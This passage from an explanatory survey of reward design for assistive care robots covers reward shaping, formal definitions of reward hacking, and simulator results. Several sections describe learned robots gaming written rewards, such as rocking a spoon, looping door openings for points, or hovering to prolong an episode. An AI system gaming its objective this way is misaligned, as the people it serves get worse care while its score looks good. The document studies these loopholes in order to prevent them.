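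The towards-only bonus shows the difference. With the bonus cut to 0.05 per centimetre, two steps of rocking earn 0.1 and incur 0.2 in penalties, a net loss of 0.1. If the arm never had a reason to wait, the straight feed would remain the best policy and the bonus would be harmless. But the woman has a tremor, and the arm sometimes has to wait for her head to swing past. Holding still for two steps loses 0.2, while rocking loses only 0.1, so the best policy rocks the spoon whenever it should hold it still. Tests on a motionless mannequin would not reveal this, because the arm would never have to wait.

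Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that some shaping terms preserve the optimal policy without being potential-based. Their method starts from any extra reward and corrects it only when it would change which action is best. Actions that were equally good under the task reward must stay equal, and worse actions must stay worse. The total extra reward may then depend on what the robot does, which is not possible with potential-based shaping.

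They tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that programs need an extra reward for exploring. Earlier safe methods either took back the exploration reward by the end of each episode or faded it out during training. The new method did better than the plain, unsafe exploration reward, which none of the earlier methods had done. However, it needs to know which actions are best, and it has to rely on the program's own estimates, which are poor at the start.

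Potentials may also change during training, for instance because the engineer has learned more about which approach path a user prefers. According to Bahrpeyma, the sum still cancels if each state keeps one potential from arrival to departure. For version k of the potential, the extra reward is γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s). (A mouth that moves with a tremor does not count as a change of potential. The distance rule stays fixed, and only the distance varies.)

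The cancellation can fail in the many learning programs that store and reuse old experience. Suppose the arm once moved from 30 to 28 centimetres, and the program stored the departure potential of −30. Later the engineer doubles the potential. If the program recomputes only the arrival potential, it gets −56, and the reward for a good move becomes −56 + 30 = −26. Recomputing both potentials avoids this error, but the robot then faces a slightly different learning problem after every revision, and the theorem does not guarantee how well it will learn under those changes.

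### A safe term can still teach badly

Wiewiora explained what potential-based shaping does to a learner in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003). Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, each an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. In Q-learning, the program corrects an estimate Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

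where r is the reward it has just received and the maximum is over the actions available next. Take one program that receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at zero. Its first error is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Take another that receives no shaping but starts with every estimate equal to the potential of its state. Its first error is also r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Wiewiora showed by induction that the corrections stay identical for as long as the two programs have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so programs that choose by comparing actions behave identically too.

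A potential is therefore a first guess about which situations are promising, and experience gradually overwrites it. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The exact equivalence holds when the estimates are stored in a table, but not, in general, for the neural networks that control most learned robots.

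Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examined a change that should make no difference: adding the same constant to every potential except the zero at the end. For the feeding arm, adding 30 turns minus the distance d into 30 − d. At γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

| What the arm does | Φ = −d | Φ = 30 − d |
|---|---|---|
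| Holds still at 30 cm | +0.30 | 0 |
| Moves from 30 to 28 cm | +2.28 | +1.98 |
| Moves back from 28 to 30 cm | −1.70 | −2.00 |
| Puts the food in from 2 cm | +2.00 | −28.00 |
| Whole feed, discounted | +30 | 0 |

Both versions have the same best policy, but each can mislead an agent early in training. With the first, an arm that does nothing at the bowl earns 0.30 a step and loses only 0.10. With the second, the arm loses 28 points when it succeeds, which outweighs the bonus of 10. Müller and Kudenko therefore derive a limit on the potential. If the agent's value estimates start at zero, the potential just before the goal must be smaller than the reward for reaching it.

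According to Klassen, Ng and colleagues advised making the potential an estimate of the best return still available. For the feeding arm, ignoring the tremor, that is the bonus minus the step penalties for the remaining distance, or 10 − 0.05d. Without discounting, the net reward is exactly 0 for each step straight towards the mouth, −0.1 for holding still and −0.2 for retreating, so the arm gets immediate feedback on whether a move was good or bad.

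Even a perfect potential of this kind may not be enough. Müller and Kudenko gave one to a program learning on a 25-by-25 grid. The program learned quickly when its starting estimates were zero, but when they were −1 or +1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. In another test, the only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. For each set of starting estimates they tried, only the matching constant led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

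When each step carried a one-point penalty instead, the right constant worked on some runs and failed completely on others. These episodes stopped after 250 steps, and setting the potential to zero at the end gave the agent a large reward wherever it was cut off. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Infinite training would have corrected this, but for the whole training budget, a shaping term that had been proven safe produced much the same behaviour as the circling bicycle.

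### Evidence from a running robot

How much the theorem helps in practice with a complicated body has to be tested by experiment. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run and turn on command. They began with a reward for following the commanded speed and penalties for problems such as high torque. They then added three terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. One version rewarded good posture directly at every step, while another used the same terms as a potential, so the robot was rewarded only for changes in them.

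Ten training runs of each kind reached similar performance. The potential version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but the researchers call both differences marginal. It was also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct version and 2.025 with neither. Its clearest benefit appeared when the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential version worked across almost the whole range, while large direct weights made the robot prioritize good posture over running. Rewarding an upright torso too heavily was especially harmful because a runner has to lean into turns.

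This tolerance may matter more than speed for care robots, because designers would want to avoid finding the right weight by trial and error on a person's face. But the robot with potentials also kept less closely to the target height of 0.6 metres. It ran at 0.639 metres, whereas the robot with direct rewards averaged 0.596. If the designer had needed 0.6 metres, the potential would have been the wrong choice.

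Jeon and colleagues did not use the formula exactly. Discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the rest of training used γ = 0.99, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. The size of the departure is easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the safe one. The remaining term is a direct reward for posture at one hundredth of the potential's weight. A reward that small would seldom decide how a robot runs, which fits the reported results, but it grows in proportion to the potential's weight.

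### A kitchen robot that earns points for opening doors

*Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a simulated household robot that helps someone who may drop things or lack the strength to lift them. The robot uses this reward to plan rather than to learn a policy, but the arithmetic of loops still applies because the planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total.

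In a simplified reward for making toast, the robot earns 5 points for opening an appliance, 5 for closing it and 5 for switching it on. Picking up food earns 20, putting it in its proper place earns 40, and reaching the goal earns 100. The rules check that the object is an appliance with a switch and that the robot is beside it, but not whether the robot has already earned those points. The planner looks up to 60 actions ahead, which is enough to open and close the same door 30 times. That would earn 300 points, three times the reward for the goal. Picking up the bread and putting it back in place 30 times would earn 1,800.

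Dash and colleagues also describe penalties for redundant actions and for the effort of every action. Either could stop this if the deductions exceeded 10 points for each opening and closing, and 60 for each time the robot picks up the bread and puts it back. The results show no sign of endless looping. The robot finished its pairs of tasks in 26 to 48 actions on average and completed about 85% of them, compared with 57% for a planner without the rewards for anticipating human failures. But the safeguard depends on the size of the deductions, so anyone who copied only the positive terms would reproduce the flaw in the bicycle's reward.

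A potential would remove the dependence on size. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where a program had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag collected. For making toast, the state would record which stages are complete, and each new stage would raise the potential once, so opening the toaster a second time would earn nothing.

### Force, comfort and a reward that is already wrong

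A penalty on force or discomfort is meant to change the best policy, so the theorem doesn't help in designing one. Writing the penalty as a potential would cancel its effect. Suppose the potential is minus the amount by which the force exceeds 10 newtons. Pressing 5 newtons too hard then subtracts 5 points, and easing off adds them back. Without discounting, the total for the spoonful is zero, so the best policy presses exactly as hard as it would with no penalty. Force penalties therefore have to stay outside the potential, with deliberately chosen weights.

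The guarantee also applies to the reward as written, even if that reward is wrong. With a contact penalty of only 1, the quick feed that hits the woman's lip returned 5 and the careful feed returned 4. Any potential changes both returns by the same amount, so the arm still learns to hit her lip, and it learns this sooner with a good potential.

A reward that seems considerate can also be wrong. Dash and colleagues reward their robot for picking up a fragile object when the person is nearby, to keep her from dropping it. If she would rather carry her own glass, no shaping term will reveal that preference.

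### When two rewards can disagree

The natural follow-up is to ask how far a written reward may depart from the intended objective before pursuing it becomes unsafe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. They call the written reward the proxy and the intended objective the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

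J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. In other words, it is possible to switch from π to π′, score better and do worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot either cleans it or doesn't.

| True values | Proxy values | A telling comparison | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone: proxy 1, true 1. Bedroom and kitchen: proxy 0, true 2 | Yes |
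| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No choice of rooms scores higher and is worth less | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5. Kitchen alone: proxy 1, true 2 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5. Kitchen alone: proxy 1, true 3 | Yes |

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless in the second row because the kitchen is worth no more than either remaining room. Ignoring the differences between rooms is harmless in the third row, but changing one number from 2 to 3 makes it harmful in the fourth, an effect that would be hard to spot from the formula.

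The safe rows are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the second row, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while one that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9. Their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy and the true reward rank the two robots in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable once random behavior is allowed.

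Skalse and colleagues' main result is that, if the policies under consideration include all those that may choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. This is because expected return adds up the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. A policy that acts partly at random can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the task allows. Except in those two cases, some small shift raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The result still holds when only policies that are close to the best, or almost free of randomness, are considered.

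The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, with rewards that depend only on the present state and what happens next. If the robot has only finitely many policies to choose from, as when it never randomises, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. A reward shaped correctly with a potential function ranks all policies as the original reward does, so it can never be hacked with respect to the original.

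The result does not mean that every feeding robot will misbehave. Practically every written reward is hackable in this sense, so the label does not separate good rewards from bad ones. The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts a policy that the woman would love but that scores poorly under the proxy, even if training would never find it. A hackable reward need not be misspecified, either. In the last row of the table, the best policy under both rewards is to clean all three rooms, and trouble arises only if the robot cannot clean all three or training stops early. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict and that hackability far from guarantees hacking. They mention an experimental study by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

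### Rewards that work only under ordinary behaviour

A more practical definition starts with how the designer came to trust the reward. A carer might steer the feeding arm by joystick through a hundred meals, never moving it fast. In those meals the woman is happier when the food arrives sooner, so delivery time looks like a good measure of what she wants. A program that minimises delivery time will move the spoon at speeds the carer never used, where faster delivery no longer makes her happier.

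*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw) defines reward hacking relative to a *reference policy*, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind or in the data. The written reward must correlate with the intended objective, with some coefficient r, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when training on the written reward leads to a policy that serves the intended objective less well than the reference policy did. The definition thus specifies what made the reward reasonable to begin with and how bad the result has to be, both of which the everyday notion leaves vague.

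It also suggests a remedy, which is to charge the new policy for straying from familiar behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the formula. With J now the average discounted reward per step, the robot maximises

J_proxy(π) − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the written reward under the reference policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

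Say the carer's arm presses too hard in 1% of steps and a new policy does so in 10%. Counting only these two kinds of step,

χ² = 0.10²/0.01 + 0.90²/0.99 − 1 ≈ 0.82

With r = 0.8, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.90, or about 0.54 standard deviations. The new policy must raise the average written reward by more than that to count as an improvement under this method. A policy that presses too hard in 2% of steps needs a gain of only 0.06 standard deviations. If the carer never pressed too hard, the penalty for doing so is infinite and acts as a constraint.

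Maximising this quantity raises the guaranteed minimum improvement in the intended objective, even if nobody has written that objective down. Laidlaw reports that the method did better than the usual way of keeping a policy close to a reference in five test environments, including training a language model on human ratings. The usual method compares only the actions that the two policies choose in a given situation. Laidlaw's method also compares how often they reach each situation, which matters for an arm that behaves normally at the lips but arrives there far too often when the mouth is closed.

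Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst intended objective that the correlation allows. In the example, their worst-case value becomes positive at the same gain of 0.54, but away from that point the two methods can prefer different policies. Their method achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw's in five environments.

Both methods need a reference policy that is already acceptable, and a feeding robot's hand-programmed movements might serve as one. They also need a value for r, which someone has to estimate by asking people how ordinary meals went. If those people are volunteers without a tremor, a correlation of 0.8 applies only to their meals. A reward for quick delivery could correlate well with their comfort but much more weakly with the comfort of the woman in the wheelchair, so the guarantee calculated from their answers would not cover her.

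## Simulated care tasks and the behaviour their rewards produce

Much of the evidence on what care robots learn from their rewards comes from Assistive Gym, the 2019 simulator whose feeding task appeared earlier. Its other five tasks are scratching an itch, washing an arm in bed, giving a drink, pulling the sleeve of a hospital gown up an arm, and lifting an arm that hangs off the bed. Erickson and colleagues trained four commercial robots on all six tasks: the two-armed PR2 and Baxter, and the one-armed Jaco and Sawyer.

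### What the seven penalties are worth

The written reward subtracts up to seven weighted penalties from the task reward, and each task uses only the penalties that apply to it. Small spheres, or particles, represent food and water.

| Penalty | Weight | What costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Arm movement | 0.25 | Moving one hand of a two-armed robot 40 cm |
| Force away from the target | 0.01 | 10 newtons for one second |
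| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 | 20 newtons for a tenth of a second |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 | One particle |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 | One particle at 1 metre per second |
| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 | 10 newtons for one second |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 | Depends on the unit of pressure |

The paper gives a formula only for arm movement; the other six are in the source code. The last column is therefore based on the assumptions that forces are measured in newtons at every step, speeds are in metres per second, particles are counted individually, and the whole force counts once it exceeds 10 newtons.

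On those assumptions, spilling one particle lowers the reward by as much as pressing on the wrong part of the woman's face with a one-kilogram weight for one second. An arm that pressed that hard on her cheek for the full 20 seconds would lose 20 points. The four robots' average returns in feeding ranged from 84 to 109, so the arm could do this and still keep most of its score. The penalty for a given force is also the same for her eye as for her shoulder.

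Erickson and colleagues intend the movement penalty to discourage high speeds, but it is proportional to speed, so its total over a trip is proportional to the distance travelled. Carrying a spoon 30 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second takes 10 steps, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. At 0.1 metres per second, the trip takes 30 steps and the total is the same, 30 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.75. Before discounting, the penalty therefore discourages detours but not high speeds. If the speed were squared, the penalty would be 0.225 for the fast trip and 0.075 for the slow one. The published formula also counts a single-armed robot's speed twice, so the Jaco and Sawyer lose 1.5 points on a trip for which the PR2 loses 0.75.

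Some of the robots' gentleness comes from outside the reward, because Erickson and colleagues capped the strength of the motors to make forceful policies less likely. They used a neural network, trained on recordings of human movement, to recognise arm poses that a real person could not reach. If a simulated arm enters such a pose, the simulator returns it to its last valid one. This keeps the arm realistic, but none of the seven penalties covers joint strain, so a robot that wrenches a shoulder is penalised only for the force of its grip.

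### What the robots learned

Erickson and colleagues trained the robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They ran it three times for each robot and task, kept the policy from the run with the highest reward and tested it in 100 new trials. Training took two hours for scratching but about six days for dressing, because cloth is slow to simulate.

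They did all this first with a passive user, who tries to hold still, and then with a user who learned alongside the robot. The success rates are for whichever robot had the highest average return:

| Task | Passive user | User trained with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 88% (Baxter) | 99% (PR2) |
| Drinking | 72% (Sawyer) | 79% (PR2) |
| Itch scratching | 54% (Jaco) | 68% (Jaco) |
| Dressing | 26% (PR2) | 89% (Sawyer) |
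| Bed bathing | 24% (Sawyer) | 81% (Jaco) |
| Arm lifting | 8% (PR2) | Not tested |

Each figure comes from the best of 12 training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. In *Improving Assistive Robotics with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jakhotiya and Haque (2022) repeated the training on three of the tasks and matched or exceeded the original results. They also tried a network with memory and a newer learning algorithm, but both helped less than they had expected.

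All four robots did poorly at arm lifting, with average returns between −162 and −228. They often lifted the arm with the thin edge of their scooping tool, which concentrated the force on a narrow strip of skin and incurred large pressure penalties. Erickson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to lift the arm while respecting the person's preferences. If they are right, a better policy existed and training failed to find it. But other rewards can outweigh a penalty, so lifting with the edge might also have been the highest-scoring policy available. An engineer could test this by scripting a lift with the flat of the tool and scoring it. A return well above −162 would suggest that training was at fault, whereas a lower one would suggest a problem with the reward.

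### A simulated user who wants what the robot wants

In the second set of experiments, the user and the robot had separate policies but maximised the same reward. The user had just enough strength to raise an arm or the head against gravity. Success rose by an average of 30.4 percentage points across five tasks, and the average return rose for 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and task. One simulated user learned to rotate an arm so that the Jaco could scratch underneath it.

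The increase in dressing from 26% to 89% also involves a change of robot. The Sawyer's average return rose from −27.6 to 56.9, while the PR2's fell from 11.5 to −1.3.

People do hold out an arm for a sleeve, so simulating a passive user probably makes dressing look harder than it is. But a simulated user that maximises the robot's reward cannot object to anything that earns reward. A real person may turn away to finish a sentence, while the simulated user would do so only if the reward favoured it. If the formula penalises a hard press on the lip too lightly, the simulated user will accept the press whenever that raises the score, so both learners exploit the flaw. The 89% measures how well a matched robot and user satisfy the formula together, and it probably overestimates how well the robot would dress anyone else.

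A simulated task may also succeed because the user, rather than the robot, is doing the work. Erickson and colleagues left arm lifting out of the second set because an active user could often lift the arm unaided. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), a study of robots that help people stand up, includes a good check for this. When the researchers reran 60 successful attempts and stopped the robot's lift partway, the simulated person failed to stand. They also found that a robot trained only with a user at a quarter of normal capability worked better with other users than one trained only with a user at full capability.

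### A user with preferences the robot cannot see

Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, removed the shared reward. In their feeding task, a Sawyer robot receives only the task reward. The simulated user also receives it but loses points for food that lands in the wrong place, misplaced force and force above 10 newtons. The table compares this arrangement with a shared reward and with a robot that estimates the user's preferences. The figures are averages over four simulated users with different preferences.

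| | Shared reward | Robot has task reward only | Robot estimates preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Points lost to stray food | 0.41 | 2.67 | 0.65 |
| Points lost to misplaced force | 0.76 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| Points lost to high force | 2.10 | 4.65 | 0.32 |
| User's total reward | 116.0 | 109.1 | 118.7 |

When the robot no longer shared the user's reward, the loss from stray food rose more than sixfold and both force losses roughly doubled. Success fell by only 1.2 percentage points, so a benchmark that counted completed feeds would have missed almost all of the harm. Even the user's total reward fell by only 6%, because delivering the food accounts for most of it. (Another table in the paper puts the high-force loss at 18.58, exactly four times as large, perhaps because it adds up the four users instead of averaging them.)

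The robot in the last column predicts the user's next movements, estimates from the interactions how much weight the user gives to each of the three dislikes, and adds the result to its own reward. The estimate affects the reward only once the robot is succeeding at the task, so the robot learns to deliver food before it learns to avoid what the user dislikes. It applied less force than the robot with the shared reward, but slightly more food missed its target.

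This is encouraging, but the robot started with a list of things a user might dislike and had to learn only their weights. The list leaves out some dislikes, such as being fed mid-sentence. The simulated users were also extreme. In the same units as before, one stray particle mattered as much to one of them as 0.2 newtons of high force for a single step, and as much to another as 2,000 newtons.

### Rewarding good manners in Assistax

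Assistax, the later simulator that Hinckeldey and colleagues built, mostly uses bonuses where Assistive Gym uses penalties. By default, the robot earns the full preference reward for force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons, and for speed between 0.06 and 0.14 metres per second. Outside the preferred range, the fraction it earns is

exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where x is the force or speed, c the middle of the range and w half its width. The fraction is 0.61 just above 3.5 newtons, 0.14 at 4.5 and 0.002 at 6. After that, the robot has almost nothing left to lose. Pressing with 100 newtons forfeits the same bonus as pressing with 10, whereas in Assistive Gym it would cost ten times as much. A reward like this needs a separate hard limit on force.

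In feeding, the default preference also conflicts with the task reward. The task reward is highest at 1 newton of contact with the mouth, but at that force the robot earns only about a third of the force bonus. At 1.5 newtons, it earns the whole bonus and loses 9% of the task reward for contact. Unless the user's weight on force is very small, the best policy presses 50% harder than the task reward was designed to encourage.

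Based on the published maximum returns, preferences account for 50% of the combined total in scratching and bed bathing, but 29% in feeding, tooth brushing and arm lifting. How the robot feeds a person therefore counts for less than the stated range of 40 to 50% suggests.

To discourage poking, a small penalty applies each time contact begins again after the first touch. The force bonus probably discourages poking more than this penalty does. A robot that lifts off the skin for one step loses 96% of that step's force bonus. If force accounts for a third of the preference reward and the preference weights sum to 1, that loss is about ten times the penalty for touching again.

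A bonus at every step makes longer episodes worth more. Bed bathing is a severe example of this problem. The robot has to wipe 52 spots on an arm. It earns up to 1 point per step for being near the closest unwashed spot and 3 points for each spot it washes, and the episode ends when the arm is clean. The published maximum task return is 1,156, which is 1,000 steps at 1 point plus 52 spots at 3.

A robot that finished in 400 steps would earn at most 400 + 156 = 556 points. If it instead washed 51 spots, held the sponge just above the last one and touched it on the final step, it could earn almost 1,156. The published reward has no bonus for finishing that would make up the difference. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive to delay, because at γ = 0.99, hovering for the remaining 600 steps is worth almost 100 points, compared with 3 for the last spot. The preference rewards add to this incentive,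 since the robot can collect them only while the episode lasts.

Hinckeldey and colleagues do not report robots hovering like this, and training may never have produced the behaviour. But they measure performance by return, so a robot that kept someone waiting with one patch unwashed would score higher than one that finished promptly. One remedy is to give the robot the reward for all the unused steps as soon as the arm is clean. Another is to make the reward for nearness potential-based, so that the robot cannot earn more by staying near.

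### Partners the robot has not met

Assistax can also train a robot with one set of simulated people and test it with another. For each task, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated people with different preferences and seven combinations of impairments, then discarded the robots that had learned with them. To make the test hard, they trained a new robot with only the five people whose preferences most favoured speed, then tested it with the other 625.

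The robot did markedly worse with the unfamiliar people. Hinckeldey and colleagues show the gap in learning curves rather than as a single number, and attribute almost all of it to the preference rewards. The robot still did the task, but no longer in the way the person liked. Its observations included each new person's preferred ranges and weights, but after training with only five people, all with strong views about speed, it had not learned to use that information. The gap shrank when the robot trained with more people, or with people picked at random.

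In a separate test, the researchers swapped partners among 32 pairs of policies per task. In one case, only the two policies that had trained together worked well with each other. They had apparently developed a private routine, a known risk when two policies learn jointly. The policies have no way to explain such a routine to a new partner, as a human carer could to a colleague.

People also move in ways that none of the training partners did. A researcher could look for dangerous movements by training a simulated user to make the robot fail, but the result might be flailing that no real person would do. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, therefore trained simulated users to cause failures while still moving plausibly. Their method, RIGID, trains a user to maximise

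−R − λD

where R is the robot's return and D measures how far the user's movements depart from those of the original training partner. (D approximates the same χ² measure that Laidlaw uses to keep a robot near familiar behaviour.) When λ is zero, the user does whatever hurts the robot's score most. When λ is very large, the user moves just like the original partner. Varying λ between these extremes traces a curve of the worst failures at each level of naturalness.

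The robot had to scratch an itch whose position only the user knew, and it was penalised for touching anything else. It succeeded almost every time with its training partner, but RIGID found many failures with movements that a classifier rated as fairly natural. Two policies that differed only in their random training seed had different curves, so the near-perfect success rate had not shown a difference in robustness.

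He, Erickson and colleagues compared these results with those from eight newcomers, who interacted with the robots in virtual reality through a system based on *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), and from one of the researchers, who tried to make the robots fail. Nobody found worse failures than RIGID had at the same level of naturalness, but the researcher found that just extending an arm could make the less robust robot rotate unstably.

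The reward did penalise contact in the wrong place, so it was not obviously at fault. But a penalty can teach a robot only about situations that occur in training. If the simulated user never extends an arm, training never penalises the robot for reacting badly to that movement.

The obvious remedy is to train on the failures. He, Erickson and colleagues compared this with two existing methods, measuring each by the area under RIGID's curve, which is lower when plausible movements do less damage.

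| Training method | Area under the curve | Success with ordinary movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.630 | 100% |
| Varying the user during training | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Adding the failures that RIGID found | 0.473 | 100% |

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (2022) introduced PALM, which learns to predict a partner's actions so that the robot can adapt to someone new. It outperformed earlier methods in that paper's tests. The RIGID paper describes both existing methods as improvements, but by these figures PALM was slightly less robust than ordinary training. Adding the failures worked best, although the same method both supplied them and evaluated the result.

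The main limitation is that the classifier learned what counts as "natural" from a simulated person, who had learned to cooperate with a robot. Fifteen volunteers judged that RIGID's movements were about as close to the simulated person's as real users' movements with similar scores were. This supports the scoring, but it doesn't show that the simulated person moves like someone with a severe tremor.

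### Bodies that give way

Assistax gains much of its speed from simple physics. A training run that takes about 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym takes roughly 20 minutes in Assistax, but every body is rigid, and there is no dressing task because there is no cloth. The newer bathing benchmark by He and colleagues instead simulates soft tissue, which they matched to measurements of a robot pushing on a medical manikin.

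The simulated person's movable joints show harm that a force penalty would miss. In the typical run where a robot had to push the forearm, one joint ended at its limit or very slightly past it, even with VoxPoser, the controller that applied the least force.

The benchmark also shows that the choice of force limit can strongly affect the pass rate. Lowering the limit from 35% to 20% of the force at which pain begins would have cut the scripted controller's pass rate from 56.4% to 35.0%, and raising it to 70% would have increased the rate to 71.4%. VoxPoser's rate would not have changed. It touched the forearm in 57 of 60 runs but completed only 20, and He and colleagues suggest that its emphasis on safety kept it from making progress after contact. They propose changing the objective on contact, for instance to how far the sponge slides along the skin. A designer could do the same with a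 written reward by rewarding closeness only until the sponge reaches the skin.

Other recent work widens the range of simulated care. *GenPHRI* (2026) generates simulations of physical contact between people and robots. Without it, someone has to choose a posture, arrange the scene and define the contact for every new request. In *Learning to Assist* (2026), a simulated humanoid learned to support a person and could handle a kind of support it had not practised. It failed at movements that required it to grasp and lift the person's arms, mainly because its hands were not dexterous enough. Arm lifting also had the lowest success rate of the tasks in Assistive Gym.

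It is uncertain how far these simulated results carry over to real care. In 2026, Wu and colleagues left learned models out of their comparisons because they considered the models too immature for physical care, given the lack of data. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends treating good simulation results as a requirement for starting laboratory trials, not as proof that a robot will be reliable in someone's home.

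## Experiments that vary or remove a penalty

Researchers run ablations to learn which term of a reward produced a robot's behaviour. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* reports several for a policy that performs a log roll, which turns an injured person from front to back with the spine straight. In the simulation, which has no robot arm, the policy selects two places on the person's body and sets how hard to push at each.

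Besides a force penalty, the written reward contains these:

| What the penalty discourages | Amount | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling too fast | Turning speed above 0.65 radians per second | 200 |
| Bending or twisting the spine | (α/α_max)² + (β/β_max)² + (γ/γ_max)² | 50 |
| Spinning the body flat on the ground | 1 − cos θ, for θ up to 90° | 50 |
| Lifting the body | Upward force while the torso is off the ground | 1 |
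| Turning the shoulders and hips unequally | Difference in their progress | Not listed |

Here α, β and γ are the three angles of the spine, and θ is the angle between the body's current direction and its initial direction. The spine can twist by at most 46°, so a 10° twist alone subtracts 50 × (10/46)² ≈ 2.4 points and a 20° twist subtracts about 9.5. A roll counts as safe only if the person ends up on their back and the spine stays within set limits, including a maximum twist of 10°.

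The researchers trained a new policy for each missing term and tested it 100 times on each of five body models:

| Version | Completed | Completed safely | Average twist | Peak force | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 85.3% | 70.2% | 3.4° | 227 N | 264.8 |
| No spinal alignment penalty | 59.1% | 0% | 12.1° | 176 N | −75.1 |
| No "gentle set down" term | 2.8% | 0% | 0.5° | 131 N | −29.7 |
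| No spin penalty | 69.7% | 65.0% | 3.3° | 247 N | 276.3 |
| No success bonus | 35.6% | 0% | 3.0° | 164 N | −56.1 |

The alignment penalty has the clearest effect. Without it, the average twist passed the limit and none of the 500 rolls was safe.

The policy trained without the "gentle set down" term, which appears to be the speed penalty, hardly rolled anyone, even though removing a speed penalty should make the rolls faster. Its return is close to the −15.9 of a fixed push too weak to move the body. A physical failure subtracts 100 points and running out of time only 20, so perhaps the early attempts went so badly that the policy learned not to roll.

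Without the spin penalty, the return rose while the number of safe rolls fell. The return may have risen partly because its formula no longer deducted points for spinning. Of the rolls this policy completed, 93% were safe, compared with 82% under the full reward. The penalty therefore seems to have helped the policy complete rolls, but it did not make completed rolls safer. The gap in safe rolls is only 26 out of 500, and the study does not report how much results varied between training runs, so the gap might disappear in another run.

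The software can also switch off the lift, shoulder-hip and force penalties, but the published table has no rows for these variants. According to the text, removing the force penalty raises the return because the policy then pushes much harder. The lift penalty may have had little effect, because even the strongest fixed push, which involved no learning, did not lift the body at the contact points clinicians recommend.

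A further penalty, with a weight of 3, was meant to keep an injured joint still, but it barely worked. The policy completed 87 to 91% of rolls, but the change in the injured joint's movement ranged from a 4% increase to a 7% reduction. The robot pushes on the torso and the limbs flop, so it has little control over how much the joint moves.

### Putting a price on each newton

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, varied a weight as well as removing terms. Their simulated arm picks a small object, such as a screw, out of an open palm, so it can't avoid touching the hand. When it makes contact with a force of F newtons, the main part of the reward is

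500 + w(50 − F)

where w is the weight on force. The paper gives separate formulas for forces below and above 50 newtons, its threshold for discomfort, but they describe the same straight line. Each extra newton subtracts w points whether the hand feels 5 newtons or 60. At w = 2, contact earns a positive reward at any force up to 300 newtons.

With the penalty weight w set to 0, the arm exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52% of 1,000 simulated episodes. With w = 1, it did so in 13%, and neither the return nor the completion time changed. With w = 2, the arm became too cautious.

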